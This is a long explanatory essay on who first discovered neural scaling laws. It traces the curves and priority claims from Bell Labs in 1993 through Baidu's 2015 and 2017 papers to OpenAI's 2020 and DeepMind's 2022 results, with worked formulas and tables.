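# Who first knew about neural scaling laws: Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind, 2014 to 2022

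## What is a neural scaling law, and what counts as knowing one?

A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts a neural network's error from the resources used to train it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training means running the program on examples and adjusting those numbers to reduce its error. When researchers increase the size of the network, the number of examples and the computing power together, the error falls along a smooth curve that a short equation can describe. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) ranks this among the most critical empirical findings in deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), and treats the laws mainly as a guide to dividing a limited amount of computing power between a bigger network and more data.

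Arguments about who found these laws mostly concern papers from three company laboratories. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), from the Chinese search company Baidu, measured how error falls as training data grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, fitted a fuller set of equations for models that predict text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, corrected OpenAI's advice on how to use a computing budget.

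| Date | Lab | Paper | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Baidu | Hestness and colleagues | Error falls as a power of the amount of training data, in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition |
| January 2020 | OpenAI | Kaplan and colleagues | A language model's loss falls as a power of its size, its data and its compute; most of any extra compute should go to size |
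| March 2022 | DeepMind | Hoffmann and colleagues | Size and data should grow in equal proportion |

OpenAI usually gets the credit for discovering neural scaling laws, but some people think Baidu deserves it. The argument resumed after Dario Amodei gave an interview in November 2024, and Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China’s Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* is one account of it. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, co-authored the OpenAI paper but had worked at Baidu before that. He recalled noticing there, in late 2014, that speech recognition models improved with more data, larger size and longer training. A second question, about secrecy, is whether the labs were already relying on such laws before they published them, and whether publication gave their competitors anything they lacked. Both questions are hard to answer without first settling what it means to know a scaling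 law.

### The quantities and the formula

The loss is the number that training is meant to lower. For a language model, it measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 2.30 if it was one tenth, and zero if it was one. Researchers average the loss over a long stretch of text that the model did not see in training.

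They then plot the loss against model size, training data or training compute. Model size (N) is the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in the model. Training data (D) is measured in tokens, the words and word pieces the model trains on. Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, which for a language model is roughly 6 × N × D. Kaplan and colleagues get the six by counting about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. They measure compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

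Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind trained to test its 2022 rule, has 70 billion parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, puts its training data at 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, or 6,800 petaflop/s-days. With the same training budget, DeepMind could have trained a model twice as large on half as many tokens. Researchers call a split between model size and training data compute-optimal if it gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget.

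A power law is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For loss and compute it reads

L = a / C^b

where a is a constant and b is the exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − b log C, so on a chart with two logarithmic axes the relation is a straight line sloping down at rate b. Baidu's paper used an older kind of plot, the learning curve, which shows error against the amount of training data, but the shape is the same. The attraction of a straight line is that anyone can extend it. A lab can train a handful of small models, draw the line through them, and read off the loss of a model that it has not yet paid for.

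Kaplan and colleagues found a small exponent for compute, about 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much compute, or a little over a million times as much. With the constant from the same paper, one petaflop/s-day gives a loss of about 2.66, ten give 2.37, and around a million give 1.33. At those losses, the model assigns the correct token a probability of about 1 in 14, 1 in 11 and 1 in 4, on a geometric average.

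That last figure is suspect, because text is not fully predictable. Many sentences could end in several ways, and no model can always predict which one the writer chose. The loss that no amount of scale can remove is called the irreducible loss, E, and a formula that includes it is L = E + a / C^b. Hestness and colleagues expected irreducible loss in most real applications, and listed mislabelled examples and the randomness of the data itself among its causes. Kaplan's group wrote that their trend had to flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of this yet and left E out of their compute formula.

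Formulas with and without a floor can fit the same experiments about equally well and agree closely about a run ten times larger, yet disagree widely about one a million times larger. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives DeepMind's estimate of the floor as 1.69, with an exponent of 0.178 for the loss above it. If the loss starts at 2.66, ten times the compute removes a third of the 0.97 above the floor. That brings the loss to 2.33, close to the 2.37 predicted by the simpler formula. With a millionfold increase in compute, the simpler formula predicts a loss of 1.33, which is below the floor, so no amount of compute would reach it. The two labs used different text and split it into tokens differently, so applying DeepMind's floor here is only an illustration.

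### Five things a lab might know

A lab that "knew about scaling" at some date could have known any of these:

1. that bigger networks with more data are usually better;
2. a measured curve, which takes training the same kind of network at several scales and plotting the results;
3. a fit that predicts runs nobody has made yet;
4. an allocation rule, the part of a scaling law that says how to split a compute budget between parameters and training tokens;
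5. any of the above with enough confidence to spend serious money on it.

Amodei remembers believing at Baidu that bigger is usually better. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he says that he and his colleagues got an "informal sense" of this but that he "didn't measure things precisely" then. Many people had the same sense, so nobody can sensibly be called the first. The essayist Gwern describes the scaling hypothesis, the idea that intelligence is simple units and simple learning algorithms applied at sufficient scale, as an old one that a few pioneers of neural networks already held. This belief is also not enough to plan a budget, since it gives no way to tell whether ten times the compute will reduce the loss by 1 percent or 50 percent. The popular version of the dispute therefore compares two different kinds of knowledge, a hunch from 2014 and a set of equations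 from 2020.

Measured curves are older than all three papers in the table. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling research, traces them to Michele Banko and Eric Brill, who saw a power law in 2001 in a task of choosing between easily confused words. It also mentions a 2016 speech recognition paper from Baidu with Amodei as lead author, so there was a plot within about two years of the hunch. Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he and his co-authors "first showed it for language" in the 2020 paper. That may well be right for model size and compute, but it is wrong for data, because Baidu's 2017 experiments had already included language models.

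Correctly predicting the result of a new training run is better evidence of knowing a scaling law than fitting a curve to finished runs, because a curve can be fitted to any set of finished runs. The clearest public case came later, in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a formula with an irreducible term to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and the prediction was highly accurate. This is a strong test and a useful standard for judging earlier claims. Hestness and colleagues proposed in 2017 extrapolating learning curves to estimate how much data and compute a target accuracy would need, but publishing that proposal is weaker evidence than relying on such a prediction for a large training run.

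OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and data. In OpenAI's rule, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27, where C is compute; in DeepMind's, both grow as C^0.50. With ten times the compute, OpenAI's rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and the data 1.9 times larger, while DeepMind's makes both 3.2 times larger. Repeated increases in compute therefore lead to very different models. OpenAI published first, and Pearce and Song reaffirm DeepMind's rule. Baidu had a similar-looking curve for the model size that best fits a given dataset, but it doesn't show how to divide a fixed amount of compute. A lab can also fit the loss curve correctly and still divide compute badly, as OpenAI did: its models' loss fell smoothly with compute, but following its rule wasted a good deal of that compute.

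Precise prediction is also a tool for driving investment, according to the AI researcher Sam Bowman, because it lets research teams propose training projects "costing many millions of dollars" and be reasonably sure of getting something valuable (quoted in Willison 2023). That confidence rests on a fit, but people can also be confident before they have a formula. Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he became convinced somewhere between 2014 and 2017, years before the OpenAI paper. Labs therefore don't all reach the five items in the same order. Someone may bet heavily on a hunch alone, or may have a good fit but lack the budget or the boss's support to act on it.

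### Evidence about what a lab knew

A publication date gives only the latest time a group could have learned something. Hestness and colleagues report that collecting their data took roughly 50 years of computing time on GPUs, the chips that do most of this work. Even a hundred GPUs running constantly would have needed six months, so some people at Baidu must have seen these curves well before December 2017. Finding out when a group first knew something therefore requires other evidence, of which there are four kinds.

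Dated internal documents, such as emails, planning memos and slides, are the best evidence because their writers did not yet know how things would turn out. Few become public, and those that do are a skewed sample, because companies release the flattering ones and their opponents in court release the unflattering ones. A memo also shows only what its writer thought, so it takes further evidence to show that the people who controlled the budget read it and agreed.

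Dated training runs are harder to dispute. Once a lab has described a model, its size and the amount of its data are facts, and they show what the lab did with its compute, though much less clearly why. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives DeepMind's rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter and puts GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 model) and Gopher (DeepMind's model before Chinchilla) at one or two. Those low ratios do not establish that neither lab knew better at the time. The same survey stresses that 20 is the best ratio only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers go far above it on purpose to get a small model that takes less compute to run. Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers often trained smaller models for longer than their rule advised, because of hardware limits. A model's ratio of tokens to parameters may therefore reflect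 an allocation rule, the memory of the available chips, or the amount of text the lab had collected.

Later recollections are poor evidence for dates, though they do include people's reasons and are sometimes the only evidence available. Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he became convinced between 2014 and 2017. But when the venture capital firm a16z asked him in an interview what had made him so confident that scaling laws would hold, he said the moment was GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The two answers may be compatible, since the questions differed a little and people can become convinced by stages. Still, someone trying to establish what OpenAI knew in 2018 could quote whichever interview suited them. Founders of AI companies also have a motive to remember seeing it early, because that is flattering.

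The weakest evidence that a lab had a law is its behaviour, such as buying many chips or making its models ten times larger. Pearce and Song write that after 2020, labs training language models put more of their resources into size and less into data, and they connect this with the conclusion of OpenAI's paper. That is plausible, and probably partly true of labs that read the paper, but a lab that had never fitted a curve and simply believed that bigger was better would have built much the same models. A lab's silence about scaling is no easier to interpret, since the lab may be guarding a formula or may not have one.

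## Who had measured such curves before Baidu?

Researchers had been fitting power laws to plots of error against the amount of training data for more than twenty years before Baidu's paper. The best early example is *Learning Curves* (1993), by Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories. They used a power law to forecast how well a network would read handwritten digits, then trained it in full to check the forecast.

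### Forecasting a network's error at Bell Labs

They had a database of 60,000 digits, and training one network on all of it took three weeks. There were many possible networks, and training just a few of them on the full database could have used up all their computing time.

To choose which model to train on a full database, Cortes and colleagues proposed training each candidate on several small samples and extrapolating its learning curve to the full size. Comparing the candidates' errors at a single small size can pick the wrong one, because their curves may cross. They drew a case in which the candidate with the lowest error at 10,000 examples is the wrong choice for any database larger than 15,000.

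Their method uses two kinds of error. Test error, on examples the network has not seen, falls as the training set grows. Training error, on the examples it learned from, goes the other way: a network can memorize a few examples perfectly, but not thousands. The two approach the same value, *a*, which is the error this network would still make with unlimited data. If *l* is the number of training examples, the formulas are

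test error = a + b / l^α

training error = a − b / l^α

where b is a constant and α is the exponent. Adding the two gives 2a, which doesn't depend on *l*. Subtracting them gives 2b / l^α, a pure power law and so a straight line on logarithmic axes. (The group found that the difference still made a straight line when the two errors had different constants.)

As an invented example, suppose a network has a test error of 5 percent and a training error of 1 percent after training on 2,500 examples, and 4 percent and 2 percent after training on 10,000. The two errors add up to 6 percent both times, so *a*, which is half the sum, is 3 percent. The difference between them halved from 4 points to 2 while the data grew fourfold, so the exponent is one half. With 40,000 examples, the difference should be 1 point and the test error 3.5 percent. Using both errors avoids having to guess the floor from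 test errors alone.

The group first tried this on simple classifiers that separated the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Curves fitted to training sets of up to 2,560 examples gave excellent predictions for much larger ones. The group then used the method to compare a digit-reading network called LeNet with a modified version that had extra feature maps, which are sets of units that detect a particular visual pattern. Training on 12,000 examples had shown that the new network would clearly do better, but the group wanted to know by how much before spending three weeks on the full training. From three measurements, they predicted that its error on the full database would be less than half that of the old network. The result of the full training agreed well with the prediction.

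Bell Labs had measured a curve, fitted it to predict a run nobody had made, and used the fit to make a decision about computing time. That was a lot for 1993, but the test was mild. The forecast went only five times beyond the largest small run, while the forecast for GPT-4 went at least ten thousand times beyond in compute. The paper also reports the prediction and the result together, so the only evidence that the prediction came first is the group's own account. The choice between the two networks was already clear without the formula, which only helped decide whether the improvement was worth three weeks of computing time.

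The 1993 method keeps the network fixed and varies the data. Cortes, Jackel and Chiang varied the network too in a follow-up, *Limits on Learning Machine Accuracy Imposed by Data Quality*. They tried to predict faults on AT&T's long-distance lines from 16,325 records of past performance. They trained networks with between 3 and 40 hidden units (the units between input and output) and estimated *a* for each by averaging its training and test errors. The estimate fell as the networks grew, then levelled off at about 24 percent near 30 hidden units. For a different type of learning machine, it levelled off at 25 percent. They concluded that the records were too noisy for any machine to do better than about 75 percent correct, while always guessing "no trouble" would have been right 67 percent of the time.

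Bell Labs researchers were measuring the effect of model size in the mid-1990s, but they were looking for the point where a bigger network stops helping. In *Method and apparatus for determining the limit on learning machine accuracy*, Cortes and Jackel patented a procedure that keeps doubling the network's capacity and re-estimating *a* until the estimate changes by less than 5 to 10 percent. The patent describes *a* as falling roughly in a straight line until the network is large enough for the task, and it contains no power law in size.

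### The theory behind the curves

The Bell Labs formula came from theory. In 1992, H. S. Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby published a paper that applied statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with very many parts, to networks with very many adjustable weights. Cortes and colleagues wrote that such calculations supported the idea that both errors approach a common value as a power law, with an exponent between one half and one, and their own measurements agreed with this.

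Shun-ichi Amari's group in Japan worked out how the exponent depends on the task. Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, took the average probability of a wrong decision on a new example, after *t* training examples, and derived four cases:

| Training labels | Machine | Error after *t* examples | Removable error left after ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | Deterministic, with one correct setting of its parameters | a / t | 10% |
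| Always correct | Deterministic, with a whole range of correct settings | a / t² | 1% |
| Noisy | Deterministic | a / √t | 32% |
| Noisy | Random to some degree | c + a / t | 10% |

The square root is familiar from statistics. Halving the error in an estimate of how often a biased coin lands heads, for example, also takes four times as many tosses.

Theory also linked data to model size. Amari's *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993) proved that for yes-or-no tasks without noise, a measure of a network's remaining uncertainty approaches *d*/*t* whatever its architecture, where *d* is the number of adjustable parameters and *t* is the number of examples. Doubling both therefore leaves the uncertainty unchanged. But the formula applies only to networks that can already represent the right answer, so a larger one just needs more examples, and a lab could not have learned from the theorem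 that a larger network would do better. *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks* (Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari, 1992) used the relation between training and test loss to choose between models, so researchers outside Bell Labs also had the idea of picking a network by its learning curve.

These theories predicted the shape of the curve correctly but overestimated its steepness in later, larger networks, for which Baidu measured much smaller exponents. A hint of this came in 1993, when Cortes and colleagues noticed that harder tasks had smaller exponents as well as higher floors. They wrote that no existing theory explained this, and suspected that the limited number of inputs to their classifiers was responsible.

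### A billion words and 300 million images

The next large measurement came from Banko and Brill (2001) at Microsoft, who asked whether the study of language had been using too little data. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, they pointed out that hundreds of billions of words were available online, while their colleagues still compared algorithms on a million words or less. The task was to pick the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "to", "two" and "too". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so the training data didn't need to be labeled by hand, an advantage that language models share.

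In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill trained five learning algorithms on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. They averaged the results over ten sets of confusable words. A curve drawn only up to a million words seemed to be levelling off, but the longer curves were still rising at a billion. The worst algorithm trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million. The curves also crossed, as Bell Labs had warned could happen. A very simple algorithm that counts neighbouring words was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion.

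They also examined a sample of the errors that one algorithm still made after training on a billion words. In 57 percent of these errors, an informative word had never appeared in the training text, which more text might fix. Another 42 percent required more understanding of context than the algorithm's inputs allowed, so more text would not help. *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, a reply to Banko and Brill, found that even a billion words of text did not give a stable estimate of how common some words are.

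Banko and Brill described their 2001 curves as "log-linear", meaning that each tenfold increase in data adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. Later researchers credit them with a power law, in which each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the error. Over a limited range the two are hard to tell apart. If the error is 20 percent at a million words and each tenfold increase removes a quarter of it, the error at a billion words is 8.4 percent. A log-linear curve with the same endpoints is never more than about a point away in between. After two more tenfold increases, the error is 4.7 percent on the power law and 0.7 percent on the log-linear curve, and one more takes the log-linear curve below zero. Hestness and colleagues wrote that the 2001 results "appear to show" a power law, which is a fair description. Banko and Brill measured their curves, but they did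 not fit a formula and use it to predict a larger run.

Google published the last big measurement before Baidu's paper in July 2017, and the same ambiguity affects it. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) used an internal Google collection of 300 million images with 375 million automatic labels, about a fifth of them wrong. They trained image networks on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, then adapted the networks to other tasks, such as finding objects in photographs. Performance rose "logarithmically" with the number of images. On a standard object-detection benchmark, a network first trained on the usual 1.2 million images scored 34.3, and one first trained on the 300 million scored 36.7.

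That is a small gain for 250 times as much data, too small to tell a logarithm from a power law. Hestness and colleagues called the logarithmic conclusion curious. That conclusion may also be partly due to the training settings, which Google's researchers had carried over from experience with a million images. One run took two months on 50 GPUs, so they couldn't search for better settings, and they warned that their results probably understate the value of data.

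Sun and colleagues varied model size a little. With 300 million images, object detection improved by 3 points for a 152-layer network but only 1.87 for a 50-layer one. They suggested that results in an earlier study had stopped improving at 100 million images partly because its networks were too small. Google's researchers thus knew by mid-2017 that data and size have to grow together, and they had a curve for data but no formula for size. They also asked several researchers privately whether more data helps, and all expected some gain, with diminishing returns.

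### Does Bell Labs deserve the credit?

If publishing power laws first puts Baidu ahead of OpenAI, it also puts Bell Labs ahead of Baidu by 24 years. The Bell Labs formula, published in 1993, included a floor, and Bell Labs checked it against a computationally demanding run. Baidu's 2017 paper discusses the theory from around 1990 and the experiments by Banko and Brill and by Google, but it does not cite the 1993 paper. Hestness and colleagues claimed, "to the best of our knowledge", to be the first to describe these trends across a broad range of applications and models. That claim is true as worded, but the paper does not mention that Bell Labs had already used a power law to forecast a network's error.

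Bell Labs had a law for only one variable and a handful of small tasks. Compute motivated the 1993 paper, but its formulas include neither compute nor network size. The experiments used handwritten digits, which left open whether translation or speech would behave the same way. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues wrote that researchers had not yet settled whether power laws should hold across most of deep learning.

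No one before Baidu had an allocation rule either. The closest precedent was the 2001 experiments, where the models grew with the data. Hestness and colleagues estimate that two of the model types grew as the 0.72 power of the number of words, or about fivefold for every tenfold increase in text. That describes how big a model gets as it learns from more text. Like Baidu's own curve for model size, it is not an allocation rule.

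The Bell Labs result also implied that a lab would soon have little reason to collect more data, because with an exponent of at least one half, a thousandfold increase leaves no more than about 3 percent of the removable error. The method was for choosing the best network for an existing database. The later argument for spending ever larger sums on training depends on small exponents, which make progress slow but sustained over many orders of magnitude, and nobody had measured those by 1993.

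Bell Labs deserves credit for forecasting a neural network's error from small runs, and popular accounts that begin with Baidu or OpenAI are wrong to omit it. It did not discover how error depends on model size or compute. But anyone who leaves Bell Labs out for that reason cannot give Baidu priority merely for fitting a power law to data. Baidu's claim has to rest on the number of applications it covered and on its findings about model size.

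## What did Baidu measure in 2017, and did it already rely on it?

Hestness and colleagues measured how error falls with more data in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They saw adding data and computing power as a safer complement to inventing better architectures (the layouts of networks), which they thought too often depended on "unreliable epiphany". Adding data and computing power looked like something a company could plan.

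### How the experiments worked

In each field, Hestness and colleagues followed much the same procedure:

1. Pick an architecture with some of the best published results, and reproduce those results on the full dataset.
2. Shuffle the dataset and take random subsets of it, each about twice as large as the last, covering a range of 100 to 1,000 times. Set aside one validation set to score every model.
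3. Generally switch off regularization, the set of techniques that discourage a network from memorizing its examples, because it can limit how much the network is able to fit.
4. Train networks of many sizes on the smallest subset and keep the one with the lowest validation loss.
5. Move to the next subset, try a range of somewhat larger networks, and again keep the best. In most cases, adjust training settings such as the learning rate (the size of each update) too.
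6. Plot the error of the winning networks against the amount of data on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line. Do the same for their sizes.

The search for the best network size is the main difference from the Bell Labs method, which kept the network fixed. In translation, with a fixed network of 17 million parameters, the error fell towards a floor as the data grew, and the error above that floor fell with an exponent of 0.36. With 48 million parameters, the exponent was 0.30. These networks were running out of capacity to learn from more data. When the researchers used the best network for each data size, the straight part of the curve became longer but less steep, with an exponent of about 0.13.

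The fitted formula is a pure power law in the number of training examples, with no constant term for irreducible error. The last two columns of this table follow from the exponents.

| Task | Exponent | Error removed by ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% | 36,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
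| Translation | 0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Image classification | 0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| Theory, slower case | 0.5 | 68% | 4 times |

Most theories had predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, but the paper reports that exponents in practice usually fall between 0.07 and 0.35. The rows are not strictly comparable, because an exponent depends partly on how errors are scored. The image exponent is based on only the network's first guess. If an answer counts as correct when any of the first five guesses is right, the exponent on the same images is 0.488, close to the predicted 0.5. Still, a change of scoring would not obviously explain a gap as large as the one for language.

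### A lower line, but not a steeper one

Two quite different kinds of network for predicting words had almost the same exponent, and so did two kinds for recognizing speech. The researchers concluded that a better architecture moves the whole line down without making it steeper. Changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, had the same effect in character models. The evidence was narrow, because it came from a couple of designs in each of two fields, and all the language models were recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time. None was a transformer, the design Google researchers had published in June 2017 and OpenAI later used.

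Architecture still matters, because when the exponent is small, a modest shift of the line lowers the loss as much as a large increase in data would. The better optimizer lowered the character models' loss by about 5 percent, a reduction that would otherwise have taken 1.7 times the data. For word models, it would take 29 times the data to match an architecture that cut the loss by 20 percent.

The best network size grew more slowly than the dataset, with an exponent of about 0.69 for most of the word models and 0.57 for images. With ten times as much text, the best word model was therefore about five times as large.

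Nobody at Baidu seems to have published a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The experiments would not have justified one, because a network smaller than the best one for its dataset might well reach the same loss with less compute if it had more text. If the size curve of Hestness and colleagues were used as such a rule, with a fixed number of passes through the data, compute C would grow as size times data, so size would grow as C^0.41 and data as C^0.59. That would put more of the budget into data than DeepMind's 2022 rule, and far more than OpenAI's 2020 rule. Kaplan and colleagues described Baidu's work as perhaps the closest to their own, but noted that Baidu had data growing faster than model size, while they had it growing more slowly.

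### Three regions, two of them measured

Hestness and colleagues sketched the full learning curve in three parts. With very little data, a network can do no better than guess. Their image networks, for example, were roughly at chance with fewer than about 25 pictures of each of 1,000 kinds of object. In the second part, the power-law region, each new example helps by a predictable amount. In the third, the curve flattens at the irreducible error. They reached this last part only in toy problems, never in a real application, so the sketch was partly a prediction.

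Even the straight part of the curve depended on some extra tuning. On the larger subsets, errors tended to drift above the line. For word models this began at about 10 percent of the Billion Word dataset, a standard collection of text, and for character models at about 2 percent. The researchers suspected poor training settings, and found that larger updates, each averaged over more examples, usually closed much of the gap. That supports their explanation, but if researchers keep tuning only the runs that miss the line, the trend will look straighter than it is.

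The paper reports fits to finished runs. It doesn't report any case in which the group forecast the result of a much larger run and then carried that run out. In this one respect it is weaker than the Bell Labs paper of 1993.

### The power law that Baidu published in 2015

Baidu had already reported a power law before its 2017 paper. In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) described a speech recognition system from Baidu's Silicon Valley lab and included a small table on the effect of data. They trained a 68-million-parameter network on random samples of their 12,000 hours of English speech and measured the percentage of words it got wrong. They wrote that the error "decreases with a power law", by about 40 percent for every tenfold increase in data.

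The second column below shows their measurements on mostly clean recordings. The other columns compare these with a pure power law drawn through the first and last points, and a power law with a floor drawn through the first, second and last points.

| Hours of speech | Measured word error | Pure power law | Power law with a floor of 5.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 15.7% | 13.8% |
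| 2,400 | 11.7% | 13.0% | 11.6% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 10.2% | 9.5% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The curve with a floor predicts the two data points not used to fit it to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The pure power law misses the middle of the table by up to two percentage points. The first tenfold increase in data removed 53 percent of the errors and the next only 39 percent, so the 40 percent rule describes only the end of the curve. Measurements on noisy recordings are more scattered but show a similar slowdown. Improvement is expected to slow like this when the network's size is fixed, as the translation experiments showed two years later. At 120,000 hours, the 40 percent rule would give an error of 5.1 percent and the curve with a floor 6.6 percent. Making full use of the extra data would have required a bigger network.

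Amodei and colleagues expected that too. They wrote that model size has to increase to make full use of the data. In a separate test, they increased one type of network from 18 million to 100 million parameters, which cut the error from 10.6 to 7.8 percent, with no sign of levelling off. They didn't fit a formula to these results. They used a 100-million-parameter network for the rest of the paper because it had the lowest error of those they tried.

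Sixteen GPUs together sustained about 50 trillion operations a second for three to five days, or around a fifth of a petaflop/s-day. Training Chinchilla later took roughly 30,000 times as much compute.

Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he came to the speech project in late 2014 as a newcomer and treated the number of layers, the size of the network and the amount of data as "independent dials that you could turn". The results kept improving, though he suspected at first that this might be a quirk of speech recognition. He also said that he did not measure things precisely "in those days", which may be right for 2014. But by December 2015 a paper with his name on it included a measured curve and described it as a power law, so the published record is stronger evidence of early measurement than his recollection. It is weaker evidence of Amodei's own role. His name comes first among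 more than thirty only because the list is alphabetical, so the order doesn't show that he led the work or made the table.

Amodei had also left Baidu before it found out whether speech was a special case. He told a16z in an interview that he went from Baidu to Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, for a year and then spent about five years at OpenAI. He is not an author of the 2017 paper. Two of its authors, Sharan Narang and Gregory Diamos, had worked on Deep Speech 2, and they and their colleagues cited that earlier paper's power law as evidence for their own.

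### Did Baidu use the curves to make decisions?

Baidu cannot have used the 2015 curve to decide how much speech to collect for Deep Speech 2, because the team already had the full dataset when it took the samples from it. The curve could have influenced later collection. Amodei and colleagues concluded that more labelled speech would keep improving the system, but they suspected that a greater variety of speakers, microphones and background noise mattered as much as extra hours. They gave no target for the number of hours or the variety of recordings.

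The 2017 paper discusses at length how people could use its findings. Researchers could compare architectures on small datasets and scale up only the best, as long as the datasets were large enough for models to do better than guessing. Managers could work out whether more data was worth collecting, and chip designers could estimate how much accuracy a faster chip would add. Hestness and colleagues report only one use of their own, which was debugging. When their language models' results departed from the power law, they searched for better settings. This was internal use of a power law, but for a much smaller decision than buying a data centre.

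They also had practical reasons to care about planning. Their largest models often ran out of GPU memory, and their longest runs took six weeks.

The sequel, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019), went much further in using the 2017 curves for planning. It started from the accuracy experts wanted in each field and worked backwards to the data, model size and time needed. For word prediction, the goal was to lower the loss from 3.37 to 2.48, which raises the geometric average of the probability given to the correct word from about 1 in 29 to about 1 in 12. The loss must fall by a factor of 1.36, and with an exponent of 0.066 this takes 1.36^(1/0.066), or about 100 times as much data. According to the size curve, the model must then be 23 times as large.

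| Task | Increase in data | Increase in model size | Parameters | One pass through the data on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 100 times | 23 times | 23.8 billion | 84 years |
| Predicting characters | 971 times | 456 times | 146 billion | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 750 times | 90 times | 18.9 billion | 44 years |
| Speech recognition | 33 times | 6.6 times | 727 million | 93 days |
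| Image classification | 81 times | 12 times | 732 million | 84 days |

A team at Baidu was calculating the requirements of language models with tens of billions of parameters before OpenAI published its scaling laws. They treated such models as a real possibility, citing a 2017 Google paper whose authors hoped to train a trillion parameters on a trillion words. They also estimated that, with a more efficient design and 2,048 chips, training the word model on one pass through the data would take about a week, though most of the chips' capacity would go unused while they waited for data or for one another.

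The forecast numbers deserve less trust than the method. The language targets were close to estimates of the irreducible loss of English, but the formula had no irreducible term, so the forecasts hold only if the line stays straight almost to the point where it has to flatten. Small errors in the exponent also matter a lot. If it were 0.076 instead of 0.066, the word model would need 57 times the data instead of 100 times. The forecasts also depend on recurrent networks remaining the best choice for language.

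The 2019 paper by Hestness and colleagues was written to advise hardware makers. Its main recommendation was to build chips with much more memory, because the language models would need 8 to 100 times what existing chips had. The same three people, Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos, took a similar approach to model size and training speed in another Baidu paper, *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*, written to help designers of the next generation of chips.

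Baidu had a fitted law and a worked-out plan for a large training run. There is no public sign that the company acted on the plan by making a purchase, collecting text, or using the curve to choose a model's size. Such evidence might exist in files that Baidu never released. The public record shows only that Baidu relied on the law to diagnose training runs and do hardware research.

### The argument over credit

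An interview led people to take up the case for Baidu again in November 2024, but there is stronger evidence for it than the interview provided. Sensi Tech Hub reports a suggestion that China may have explored these ideas before the United States, but supports it mainly with Amodei's hunch of 2014. Baidu's supporters can also point to a power law published in December 2015, and to one covering four fields, including language, published in December 2017. Both came well before OpenAI's paper of January 2020. OpenAI's researchers cited the 2017 work, so they were not hiding it.

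The case for OpenAI is that Kaplan and colleagues fitted separate laws for data, model size and compute, while Baidu's laws use only the amount of data as the variable. Baidu varied model size in 2015 and 2017 but published no formula for how loss falls as model size or compute grows. Some of OpenAI's trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude, and its researchers also recommended how to divide a compute budget. That advice turned out to be wrong, but a lab with a fixed number of chips and plenty of text could still do more with OpenAI's equations than with Baidu's.

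Baidu deserves credit for showing that power laws in data hold across modern deep learning, and for being the first to show this in language, while OpenAI deserves credit for the laws in model size and compute. It is therefore true that Baidu discovered scaling laws before OpenAI if that refers to the data laws, and people who start the story in 2020 are unfair to Hestness and his co-authors. It is odder to say that China discovered them first, because Baidu's lab was in Sunnyvale, California, and many of its staff came from American universities and companies.

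The story has become more appealing as Amodei has become more famous. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 ran a profile, *百度最狠前员工* (2026, roughly "Baidu's fiercest former employee"), that called the Deep Speech 2 findings an early form of the scaling laws. It says Diamos got Amodei hired after seeing code Amodei had written at Stanford. That may be true, but it is a recollection published twelve years later.

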